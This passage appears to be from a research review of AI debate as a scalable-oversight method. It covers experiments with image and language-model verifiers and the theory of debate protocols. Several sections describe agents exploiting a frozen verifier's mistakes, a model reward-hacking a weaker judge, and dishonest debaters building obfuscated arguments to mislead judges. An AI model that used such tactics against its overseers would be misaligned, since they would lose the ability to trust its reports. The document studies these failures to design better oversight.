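The next table gives answer accuracy when the trained verifier could also see which class the first agent had named (and the rival's class, if there was one). It repeats the frozen results from above for comparison, though those come from exhaustive search and a verifier that saw only the cells.

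| Procedure | MNIST, frozen | MNIST, trained | Whitened Fashion-MNIST, frozen | Whitened Fashion-MNIST, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 90.44% | 94.42% | 50.62% | 75.46% |
| Two turns, critic only | 95.25% | 93.37% | 73.30% | 75.36% |
| Two turns, early rival | – | 94.02% | – | 76.23% |
| Two turns, late rival | – | 94.05% | – | 75.50% |
| Four turns, critic only | 95.30% | 88.91% | 73.56% | 65.49% |
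| Four turns, early rival | – | 88.29% | – | 67.50% |
| Four turns, late rival | – | 88.78% | – | 66.75% |

Training the verifier removed debate's advantage. On raw digits, verifier accuracy was 94.42% with consultancy and 94.07% with the best form of debate. On whitened clothing, two-turn debate with an early rival was 0.77 points ahead of consultancy. That lead is too small to mean much, because consultancy scored 76.58% in another run with longer training and a slightly larger network. In a smaller test on photographs, debate led by about one point, which the researchers estimate is not statistically significant.

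The trained verifier's accuracy was within 0.15 points of the first agent's in every case, so it almost always named the class that the agent had named. The agent names whichever class will earn the most confidence from the verifier, so it tells the truth only if false claims usually earn less. Training on true labels teaches the verifier to be less confident when the cells don't fit the claim. On most images, this is enough to make the true class the agent's best choice, so the verifier can safely adopt it.

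In separate runs, the consultant's answers improved when it searched more masks. On whitened clothing, accuracy rose from 73.6% with 324 masks to 76.6% with 1,296. Random masks averaged only 64.6% on the same data with a verifier of the same design, so well-chosen evidence can be much better than random evidence once the verifier can interpret it. On photographs, selection hardly helped, with 47.0% accuracy against 46.1% for random masks.

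### How thorough was the search?

With equal numbers of evaluations, the debating agents searched less thoroughly than the consultant. The consultant looked at 2.2% of all masks, while the agents looked at 0.37% of the possible combinations of moves in two-turn debate and 0.09% in four-turn debate. An agent making the first of four moves considered only six of the 36 cells, so it would usually miss the best one.

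This may be why four turns did so much worse than two with trained verifiers, a result the researchers couldn't clearly explain. With exhaustive search and a frozen verifier, two and four turns gave almost the same answer accuracy, and four turns gave better verifier accuracy on all six sets.

The limited search also makes it harder to judge how much training protected the verifier from the consultant. The best of 1,296 random masks ranks, on average, about 45th among all 58,905, so the consultant that faced the trained verifier was somewhat weaker than the one that exploited the frozen verifier. An exhaustive search against the finished verifiers would show how many of their mistakes the sampled search missed.

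### Does it help to know who revealed what?

Each debate had a control in which the verifier saw the same kind of evidence but couldn't tell which agent had revealed which cell. Because the opponent still chose half the cells, these controls measure the value of knowing the source, not of having an opponent.

Knowing the source helped the verifier when it could not see the first agent's claim. On raw digits with a critic, the verifier was right 92.3% of the time with this information and 87.0% without it in two-turn debate, and 85.2% and 73.7% in four-turn debate. But the verifier may only have used the source to guess which digit the first agent had named. When it could see the claim, the gap shrank to 88.9% against 87.9% in four-turn debate and reversed slightly, to 93.3% against 94.1%, in two-turn debate. The verifiers that saw the claim also used a narrower network, which could explain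 part of the change.

Consultancy gave the highest verifier accuracy of all, 95.8%, when the verifier couldn't see the claim. Some of that accuracy might come from which cells the consultant shows rather than what is in them, as with the private codes in an earlier section. Giving the same cells to a verifier trained on random masks would help separate the two.

Under the early-rival rule from the first section, both agents often named the same digit, and the verifier was right only about 58% of the time when it couldn't see the claim. When it could see the claim, it was right 94% of the time. The cells may have been no more informative than before, since the verifier could now repeat the first agent's answer.

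### A verifier trained only to judge the claim

The researchers also tried a verifier that answered only whether the first agent's claim was true. This setup seems closer to the task in oversight, but it failed almost completely. In ten of thirteen versions, the first agent's answers were right between 9.8% and 10.3% of the time, which is no better than chance. The best version reached 20.4%. Meanwhile, the verifier's training loss kept falling, so by that measure it was improving.

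One likely reason is that such a verifier learns only about the claims the agent makes. Suppose the agent names digits at random, so that 90% of its claims are false. A verifier that gives every claim a probability of 10% is well calibrated and has a loss of only 0.47 bits. But every claim then earns the agent the same reward, so it gains nothing by telling the truth. A verifier that has to name the digit learns about the true class from every image, even when the agent never names that class.

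The researchers recommend training the verifier to give a probability for every possible answer. This works for ten digits, but they don't know how to do it for questions with a thousand possible answers or free-form answers.

### Attaching signals to the cells

Real debaters can explain their evidence as well as show it. As a minimal form of explanation, the researchers let the agents attach one bit to each revealed cell. The bits had no fixed meaning, so the agents and the verifier could settle on any use for them.

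The bits made almost no difference to accuracy. On whitened clothing, two-turn debate gave 72.0% answer accuracy with them and 71.6% without, while consultancy gave 72.5% with them and 73.6% without. The verifier reacted to the bits, but in debates the first agent mostly used its bits to repeat its claim, which the verifier could already see. Beyond that claim, the bits carried very little information about the true class.

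This isn't strong evidence against arguments in general, because four bits can't express much of an argument. The researchers also point out that a verifier with unlimited computing power could work out any argument from the evidence. They therefore suspect that arguments help more when the verifier lacks computing power than when it only lacks evidence.

### Does the opponent only prevent exploitation?

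The researchers conclude that, in these experiments, the opponent mainly stops the first agent from exploiting the verifier's mistakes. Debate barely improved on averaging over random masks when the verifier was frozen, and it lost its advantage over consultancy when the verifier was trained. If the opponent were helping the verifier check answers it couldn't otherwise check, a trained verifier should still benefit.

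This seems like the best explanation of the frozen results, but the trained results support it less strongly. The debaters searched a smaller share of their options than the consultant did, and the verifiers were small networks that may have been unable to learn to judge a debate. The researchers don't rule out that larger verifiers and more complex images would favour debate.

Preventing exploitation may also be valuable enough by itself. The researchers trained their verifiers on the true class of every image. In oversight, people often lack reliable answers to train on, so they may have to use a verifier with mistakes they can't find, and the frozen results are then more relevant. (People could still train a verifier on easier questions with known answers and hope that its skill carries over.)

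A test with language models found a similar effect. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker, frozen model as the verifier. When the verifier saw only the solution, the model learned to exploit the verifier, and its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. When a critic also attacked each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak for much longer. This verifier read the whole solution, so it was limited by its ability rather than by missing evidence.

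However, an opponent protects the verifier only if the rules keep both sides in balance, because the critic can exploit the verifier too. In early runs with no limit on the length of critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and soon won almost every time, because the verifier favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words. The image debates have such a limit built in, since the opponent can never show more than two cells.

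### The missing comparison with a verifier that chooses for itself

The follow-up includes random cells, a helper, a lone advocate and two opponents, but not a verifier that picks its own cells by information gain. No published experiment seems to compare such a verifier with both an advocate and opposed agents on the same inputs with the same budget.

Several studies cover parts of this comparison. AFABench tests many ways for a verifier to choose pixels, but it has no agents with an interest in the verdict. Covert and colleagues tested a greedy method that chose from 64 patches of CIFAR-10 photographs. With 6 to 20 patches, it was clearly more accurate than random patches, a centre crop or a fixed selection, though it was slightly less accurate with very few. Seven of 64 patches is about the same share of an image as four of 36 cells. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* lets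 a language model that judges debates ask a few factual questions of its own, but it doesn't test the judge with questions and no debate.

*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with a system that checks ten attempts at the same office task. One part investigates claims on which the attempts disagree, favouring checks that seem likely to be informative, based on informal judgement rather than calculation. Another part tries to refute claims on which all the attempts agree. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average score across five benchmarks was 49.6 for a single attempt, 54.3 with the first part, 52.6 with the second and 56.1 with both. Informative checks and deliberate attacks may therefore find different errors. But the same model did all the work with a single goal, so the verifier wasn't weaker than the model it checked, and nobody gained from a wrong verdict.

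Economists have modelled a similar choice between a judge who investigates and one who listens to both parties. Shin, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, finds that listening to the parties is better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, find that neither approach is always better. In their model, the judge who investigates averages a neutral sample, while the judge who listens to the parties uses each side's most favourable piece of evidence.

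It is a standard result in statistics that whether the two most extreme measurements give a better estimate than the average of all of them depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose a judge estimates a quantity from ten noisy measurements. If the errors are spread evenly over a fixed range, the midpoint between the highest and lowest measurements has a typical error about a third smaller than the average of all ten. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the midpoint's typical error is about a third larger. But Kobayashi and Froeb's investigator doesn't look for the most informative evidence, so their result doesn't settle the question for a verifier that does.

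The image experiment would be easy to extend. It would need these versions, each with four cells per image:

1. Chance draws the cells.
2. The verifier picks each cell by its expected information gain about the class.
3. The verifier hears the strong model's claim first, and picks each cell by its expected information gain about whether the claim is true.
4. A helper picks the cells.
5. An advocate picks the cells.
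6. Two opponents pick two cells each.

The second and third versions could estimate information gain with the methods of Covert et al. or Gadgil et al. They should also include a planner, since planning sometimes helped most with about four queries. The follow-up suggests also testing the sixth version with three cells for the first agent and one for the opponent, because an even split leaves the first agent little room to make its case.

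Each version needs a frozen and a trained verifier, several training runs, and an exhaustive search for misleading masks at the end. With 10,000 test images and accuracies near 94%, two independent results would typically differ by about 0.3 percentage points by chance alone. Differences between training runs could be larger.

The test should report verifier accuracy and answer accuracy separately, because letting the verifier choose its own cells could improve verifier accuracy but reduce answer accuracy. In the second version, the claim doesn't affect which cells the verifier looks at, so a strong model given the verifier's selection rule can predict what the verifier will see and conclude. The model's best answer is then whatever the verifier would have concluded, which makes the two accuracies equal. If the verifier is right on 85% of digits, so are the model's answers. With random cells,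 the verifier was right on only 60.6% of digits, but the model's best answers were right on 93.5% because the model couldn't predict the cells.

A verifier that chooses its own evidence may therefore need to be somewhat unpredictable. It could pick at random among the most informative cells, much as a quantilizer does. Each query would then yield a little less information, but the model couldn't prepare for particular queries. The third version might need less randomness, because the verifier can aim its queries at the weak points of each claim. The model can still choose the claim that holds up best against these queries, but it has only ten to choose from, whereas the consultant could also choose among 58,905 masks for each claim.

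## Statements about the whole, with a check of one disputed point

In the image experiments, the agents could attach only one bit to each cell they revealed, so they could say almost nothing about the cells that stayed hidden. Real debaters can describe evidence that the verifier hasn't seen. If a description is false, the opponent can challenge it.

Suppose the advocate in the ten-bit example must write out all ten bits, including six ones. If the claim is false, only four of the bits are ones, so at least two entries are wrong. An opponent who can see the bits points to a wrong entry, the verifier checks that bit, and the claim fails. If the claim is true, the advocate can write an accurate list, and any entry the opponent disputes will be right. The verifier therefore needs to check only one bit, compared with nine when the opponents could only reveal bits.

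A verifier that checks three random entries without an opponent's help catches a list with two errors with probability

1 − (8 × 7 × 6)/(10 × 9 × 8) = 8/15.

Checking only entries that say "one" can raise this to 4/5, as in the earlier rule where the advocate names six positions. But random checks quickly become useless as the list grows. If a list of 1,000 entries contains two errors, three random checks find an error only 0.6% of the time, while an opponent who knows the errors' positions still needs only one check.

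### The cat-or-dog game

Irving and colleagues proposed a game for people that works on the same principle. Two debaters see a photograph of either a cat or a dog, and a judge who can't see it has to decide which animal it shows. The debaters can say anything and mark rectangles on a blank background, but each may reveal only one pixel in the whole game.

Suppose the photograph shows a cat. The honest debater says the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar can't accept this, so the liar says the picture shows a dog playing in grass and the green spot is a blade of grass. The honest debater then marks a thin rectangle around the spot and replies that if the spot were a blade of grass, the top or bottom of this rectangle would be green too. The argument continues until the two disagree about the colour of one pixel, and the honest debater reveals that pixel.

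One pixel is almost no evidence about whether a photograph shows a cat. It decides the game only because it contradicts something the liar has already said. Often neither debater has to reveal a pixel, because if one states a pixel's colour and the other doesn't reveal that pixel to disprove it, the judge can assume the statement is true.

Irving and colleagues built a website for the game and played it. They found it very hard to lie successfully against someone who knew how to play, but they ran no formal experiment.

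### How many bits a verifier needs without statements

Two standard measures describe what a verifier can do if nobody makes statements. Buhrman and de Wolf (2002), in *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity*, survey both:

- Decision-tree complexity is the number of bits that the best query strategy has to read on the worst input, if each query can depend on earlier answers. It applies to a verifier that searches alone.
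- Certificate complexity is the smallest number of true bits that prove the answer, again on the worst input. It applies to a verifier that sees evidence somebody else has selected.

In the ten-bit example, the decision-tree complexity is nine and the certificate complexity is five.

The gap between the two measures can be much larger. Suppose 1,024 bits form 32 groups of 32, and the claim is that every group contains at least one 1. A verifier working alone may have to read all 1,024 bits, because the only 1 in each group could be the last bit it reads in that group. But an advocate can prove a true claim by showing a single 1 from each group, and a critic can disprove a false claim by showing a group of 32 zeros. Either way, 32 well-chosen bits are enough.

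Selection doesn't help at all for some questions, such as the parity of 1,024 bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even). As with the ten bolts in an earlier section, a single hidden bit leaves the answer open, so both measures are 1,024.

### Debate query complexity

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a similar measure for debates with statements. Two debaters see the whole input and take turns writing bits. The verifier can read any bit of the input or the debate, and can choose each query based on earlier answers. The debate query complexity of a question is the smallest number of bits the verifier must read, in the worst case, under a protocol in which the honest debater can always win.

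Their main method, cross-examination, extends the idea of the challenged list. It treats the claim as the result of a computation, which they describe as a circuit. Each step, or gate, computes one bit from two earlier bits, and everyone knows how the gates connect. The protocol is:

1. The advocate writes down the output of every gate.
2. The opponent either accepts this or writes the number of a gate that it says is wrong.
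3. The verifier reads the gate's number, the output that the advocate gave for it, and its two inputs.
4. The opponent wins if the output doesn't follow from the inputs, or if the gate is the last one and its output contradicts the advocate's claim. Otherwise the advocate wins.

An honest advocate can't lose, because all its gates are correct. If the claim is false, the advocate must either give a final output that contradicts the claim or get some gate wrong. In the second case, the opponent can point to the earliest gate whose output is wrong. That gate's inputs are correct, so the verifier can see that the output doesn't follow from them.

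If the circuit has *s* gates, the verifier reads log₂ *s* bits for the gate's number and three more for its output and inputs. That is 20 + 3 = 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion. Most of these bits only identify the gate to check, so for a person this would be like following one reference and checking one small step.

In a debate about parity, for example, the advocate writes down whether the number of ones so far is odd or even after each new bit, which takes 1,023 gates. The opponent points to one gate, and the verifier checks it, which usually involves only one hidden bit. The whole debate takes 10 + 3 = 13 queries. If the verifier instead checked three random gates, it would catch a single wrong one only 0.3% of the time.

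The debate on the question about 32 groups is even shorter. The critic uses five bits to name a group that it says has no ones, and the supporter uses another five to name a position in that group. The verifier then looks at that position.

| Claim about 1,024 bits | Verifier alone | Selected true bits | Debate with statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one bit is a 1 | 1,024 | 1 if true, 1,024 if false | 11 |
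| Each of 32 groups contains a 1 | 1,024 | 32 | 11 |
| The number of ones is odd | 1,024 | 1,024 | At most 13 |

No debate can do much better. A verifier that makes ℓ queries, each with two possible answers, can follow at most 2^ℓ paths, and across all of them it can look at fewer than 2^ℓ different places. If the right answer depends on every bit of the input, each bit must be one of those places, or the verdict could not depend on it, whatever the debaters did. The verifier therefore needs more than log₂ *n* queries for an input of *n* bits, which is at least 11 for 1,024 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a verifier that chooses queries at random and may be wrong up to a third of the time still needs at least log₂ *n* − 3.

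### How far this extends

Cross-examination can also shorten a debate that already has a competent judge. After the debate, the advocate writes out every step of the judge's reasoning, and the opponent points to a mistake. The verifier then checks only one step of that reasoning instead of judging the debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the questions a verifier can decide with a number of queries proportional to log *n* are exactly those in a class called PSPACE/poly. These are the questions that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took, if it also had a reasonably short crib sheet for each input size. ("Reasonable" here means at most some fixed power of *n*.)

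They conclude that an input of a million bits needs only about 20 queries, however complex the problem is. This is too optimistic, because their theorem allows any fixed multiple of log *n*. For example, if the judge's reasoning takes *n*³ steps, the bound is 3 × 20 + 3 = 63 queries, which is still small for an input of that size.

The computations in this class can be far too long to write out. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers below a very large limit. The advocate states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is also wrong, so the opponent picks that half and the advocate divides it again. With a limit of 2¹⁰⁰, the dispute narrows to a single number after 100 rounds, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime. But the honest debater needs to know the right count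 for every range, which is why the theory gives debaters unlimited computing power.

### What the query count leaves out

The count doesn't include the length of the debate. In the example with a million gates, the advocate writes a million bits and the opponent has to check them. That may be acceptable if both are machines, since human time is usually the scarce resource. But the verifier also has to know which steps the computation should contain and how they connect. For a legal contract, somebody must first decide what would make it acceptable, and the protocol doesn't check that decision.

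The claim must also divide into steps that the verifier can judge separately. This is awkward when many weak pieces of evidence support a conclusion, because the conclusion may survive an error in any one of them. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it.

The rule for scoring those statements should penalize overconfidence. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a liar who gives a statement a 99.99% chance of being true when the honest figure is 98%. If the winner is whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the liar wins 98% of the time. They therefore score debaters by the logarithm of that probability, which penalizes the liar heavily when the statement is false. The honest debater then comes out ahead by about 0.12 bits on average.

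A more serious weakness is that the whole verdict depends on one final check. Suppose a computation has a million steps and the verifier consistently misjudges ten of them. On average, only one random check in 100,000 would land on any of these steps. But a dishonest advocate who knows about them can put its error in one of them, and a dishonest opponent can use them to discredit an honest advocate. The consultant in the image experiments exploited a frozen verifier's mistakes in much the same way.

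### Errors that nobody can find

The opponent must also be able to find the error. In the ten-bit example it can compare the list with the bits, but in a long argument it may detect that the conclusion is wrong without finding the error behind it.

Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Suppose a dishonest advocate says that this number is prime. A fast test shows that it isn't, so the opponent knows the claim is false. The advocate then splits the claim in two, saying that the number has no factor below some value *X* and none above it. One of these statements must be wrong, but if the opponent could always tell which one as the advocate kept dividing the range, it could factor the number. Nobody knows an efficient way to do that, so the opponent has to guess.

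The same thing can happen with an ordinary argument. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must be right, and one is wrong. If neither debater knows which one, the honest opponent can only say that each step has a 1% chance of being wrong. A dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. If the verifier checks one step, it will almost certainly find nothing wrong in either case. It would have to check 50 steps to have even a 50% chance of finding the error.

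Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust an argument that depends on such a hard search. They are more worried about what happened when people debated physics problems. They thought a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one for every physics question they had been studying. To build one, the debater chooses a plausible supporting statement that has about a 50% chance of being true if the main answer is wrong, argues that it implies the answer, and repeats. Barnes and Christiano give examples but no success rate, so it is hard to tell how often a judge would be fooled.

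Honest arguments didn't look much simpler. Two of them already had about 30 statements each when less than half of the argument had been written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a statement for the honest side to win. An expert may know the answer from experience, while the argument that would convince a layperson is long and unfamiliar even to the expert.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only when a random search would find a flaw in the argument. The argument must therefore be either short enough to search or robust enough that it is wrong only if it contains many flaws.

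### Doubly-efficient debate writes everything out

One response is to require the advocate to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, as in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). The opponent can then find any error by going through the steps one at a time. For a computation with *T* steps, the honest debater does work roughly proportional to *T* log *T* and wins even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

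This guarantee depends on both debaters being able to predict accurately what a person would say about each step. It also does not cover arguments too long to write down, such as the count of primes.

Human judgements also vary from person to person. In one example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and it has to exclude studies with clear flaws. The advocate says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a particular study. If the opponent disputes this, the verifier asks human raters and compares their answers with the advocate's figure. If the opponent doesn't object, the debaters jointly draw a random number to decide whether the study counts as flawed, so neither controls the result.

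Small errors in many such probabilities could add up to a wrong conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that changing every judgement's probability by at most δ changes the final answer's probability by less than *K*δ, for some fixed *K*. The number of human ratings then grows with *K*² and doesn't depend on *T*, but it can still be impractically large. Even with *K* = 1, the protocol as written tests whether the advocate's figure is within 1/600 of the true one, which takes about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. A better analysis might reduce this number considerably.

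The protocol also doesn't solve the problem of a verifier with consistent blind spots. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when human judgement is wrong on some set of questions.

### Prover-estimator debate asks for probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to keep the advantage of not writing everything out. They change the opponent's task so that it no longer has to find the error:

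1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states how likely it thinks each answer is.
2. The prover splits its claim into a few smaller ones.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The prover picks one whose probability it says is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat this with the chosen claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

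The prover gains if the estimator's later probabilities, or the final human judgement, move in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if they move the other way.

Suppose a false claim rests on ten smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator gives each smaller claim a 90% chance of being true and reports that exactly one is false, which is consistent with its estimate that the main claim is false. The prover has to bet against one of the 90% figures. If it bets that a figure is too low and a person then checks that claim, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. Its average gain is zero, so the estimator has defended its estimate without locating the error.

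If all ten claims are true and the prover knows it, the same bet gains 0.1 every time. But if the main claim depends on 1,000 smaller claims all being true, a dishonest estimator could give each one a 99.9% chance and still reject the main claim, and the prover would gain only 0.001.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. If a conclusion depends on 100 steps all being right, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion's chance of being wrong could be as high as 100%, so ρ is 100. Now suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. This conclusion would be wrong only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies were wrong,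 so ρ is only 4, however many studies there are. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance.

If no stable argument exists, the protocol may reject a true claim, but it still doesn't reward false ones. The honest prover must also know the answer to every smaller claim in its argument. Under these conditions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a prover trained to its best strategy answers almost all questions correctly, but they don't prove that the judge can tell who is right in each debate.

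The way an earlier version of the paper defined stability caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects this, but the result is still far from a practical method. The proof shows that a good estimator exists by constructing one using the right answers, which nobody would have in training. The upper bound on the estimator's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* smaller claims per round, which is about a billion when *q* is 10. The reward for honesty can also be small. With ρ = 4 and five levels of splitting, the guaranteed average is 1/4⁶, or 1/4,096, so detecting it in training might take thousands of debates.

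### When one prover and random checks are enough

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether an opponent is always necessary. They point out that debate needs two equally capable models, at least one of them truthful. If the opponent is weaker or has no reason to object, a false claim can pass.

Their alternative uses a single prover and works if the conclusion stays correct when a small share of the human judgements are wrong. Suppose that share is up to 1%, so the verifier only needs to detect a higher error rate. The prover commits to an answer for every judgement, and the verifier checks 300 at random. If more than 1% are wrong, the verifier finds at least one error about 95% of the time. A separate interactive proof confirms that the prover carried out the rest of the computation correctly.

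Chen and colleagues argue that important conclusions should be robust in this way because human judgement is unreliable anyway. Asking several people the same question can make a conclusion more robust. This robustness is close to the stability that prover-estimator debate requires, so some of the arguments best suited to that protocol may not need an opponent.

But they also cite a proof that no single-prover method can work for every computation of this kind. Suppose a conclusion depends on whether the number of yes answers to 1,024 questions is odd. A single false answer reverses the conclusion, and 300 random checks would miss that answer 71% of the time. An opponent who knows which answer is false can expose it with one check.

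## Language models and people as verifiers

In text debates, the debater who selects facts usually also argues about them, so an experiment can change both the selection and the arguments at once. Experiments that vary which facts the verifier sees, or who picks them, are directly relevant to how evidence should be chosen. Experiments that show the verifier everything and vary only who argues are indirectly relevant, because they measure how well verifiers use the evidence they are given.

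### A few factual checks during a debate

The closest match to a verifier with a small budget is a 2026 pilot experiment on debate. Maiorino later audited and repeated it with a collaborator in *Testing failure modes of debate-style AI control schemes*. The pilot used page-long descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. In each debate, two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B read the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds.

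The verifier read only the debate, but it could put a few queries to an oracle, another copy of the model that had the description. The oracle reported whether the description supported an assertion ("yes"), contradicted it ("no") or didn't address it. The verifier chose which assertions to query, but only from those the debaters had made. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won, out of 318 debates.

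| Verifier | No queries | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B (much smaller) | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

With 20 queries, the larger verifier made no mistakes in a subset of 39 debates. But both verifiers did worse with a few queries than with none. That can't happen on average to a verifier that interprets evidence correctly, since it could always ignore the extra evidence.

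In the pilot, the debates that the verifier got right without queries but wrong with them showed two patterns. In about 60% of the larger model's new mistakes, the oracle seemed to deny something true that the honest debater had said. For instance, the text stated that an institution had paid a penalty but didn't mention whether there was a dispute. When the verifier asked whether it had paid "without dispute", the oracle answered "no". In about 80% of the smaller model's new mistakes, the oracle confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, and the verifier counted this in that debater's favour.

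Such a confirmation is weak evidence of honesty. Suppose an honest debater makes ten true assertions, while a dishonest one makes nine true assertions and one false one. The verifier thinks a debater is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and checks one assertion at random. If the oracle confirms it, the probability that the debater is honest rises only from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.9), or 53%. The check would be decisive if an opponent pointed to the false assertion, as in the protocols of the previous section, but in the pilot the verifier chose what to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it is an open question whether debates between real language models can work with as few queries as their theory allows.

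Maiorino's audit then found two serious bugs. Every "not addressed" reached the verifier as "no", which would explain the answer about the dispute, and nearly all the queries reached the oracle garbled. Maiorino withdrew the conclusions about why the queries did harm and ran a series of corrected experiments. The effect shrank:

| Experiment | Rise in the verifier's error rate, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
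|---|---|
| Pilot, with bugs, a few queries | 7.2 (4.6 to 10.2) |
| Same debates, bugs fixed, a few queries | 3.4 (1.3 to 5.9) |
| New debates, two queries | 3.9 (2.2 to 5.7) |
| Those new debates, judged by one earlier verifier and one new one, one query | 3.8 (1.8 to 5.8) |
| New worlds and stronger models, one query | 0.77 (0.43 to 1.10) |

(In the third experiment, the verifiers should have judged each debate a second time with the two answers in swapped positions, but by mistake the positions stayed the same. A reanalysis that allows for this puts the rise at 4.6 points.)

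Part of the harm seems to come from asking questions at all. When Maiorino replaced the oracle's answers with exchanges that contained no information, the error rate still rose by 1.6 points. Much of the harm disappeared when a fresh copy of the verifier was shown the same questions and answers in a neutral table, although a later test was less clear. The verifier may be biased toward a line of questioning it started.

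The last experiment had 1,070 questions and seven verifiers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 argued for the truth against Claude Fable 5.1. The verifiers were wrong 4.34% of the time with no queries, 5.11% with one and 4.29% with six. Most of the mistakes came from the weakest verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was wrong 21% of the time without queries, while the other six were wrong between 0.2% and 2.9% of the time. The small rise with one query is uncertain because about one query in ten broke or may have broken the rule against simply asking for the answer. If such queries changed the verdict in just 0.25% of sessions, the rise could disappear.

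The difference was larger when the verifiers could read the whole description. They were wrong 0.59% of the time when they read only the description and 2.41% of the time when they also read the debate, so the debate made them less accurate.

These experiments suggest that a few checks chosen by the verifier add little to a debate between language models, but the experiments can't show whether someone else would have chosen better or worse checks.

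### A critic when nothing is hidden

With code or mathematics, the verifier can often see the whole answer but cannot judge it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies such cases with programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solves the problem. Another copy, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it. Both then argue for their positions, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

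Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's forum post *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) adds mathematics problems. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of an F1 score for right solutions and an F1 score for wrong ones. F1 for right solutions combines the share of accepted solutions that are right with the share of right solutions that the verifier accepts. Because macro-F1 also includes the score for wrong solutions, a verifier can't score well by accepting everything.

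| Task | Strong model / verifier | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
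| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight rows as gains for debate over consultancy. But in one of the five, gpt-oss on mathematics, the verifier did just as well with the solution alone as with debate. Debate beat consultancy there only because the proposer's defence misled the verifier. Adding a critique to the solution clearly helped in four rows, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing.

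Debate helped mostly by getting the verifier to reject more wrong solutions. In the three code and logic rows where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected about as many right solutions as before.

Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic helps only if it is better than the verifier at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the verifier checks the critic's points instead of just summarizing them. To test the second condition, they reviewed transcripts in which the verifier reached the right verdict. The verifiers that gained from debate usually did some checking of their own, with or without a critic. But the gpt-oss verifier checked code in 67% to 82% of these cases without a critic and in only 16% to 31% with one. The original study had five pairs of models, and both conditions failed in the same two,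 so it is hard to tell which condition matters more.

The forum post also casts doubt on how much the successful verifiers really checked. It compares the verifier's recall, meaning the share of cases of a given kind that it labels correctly, when the critic is right and when the critic is wrong:

| Strong model / verifier | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
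| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

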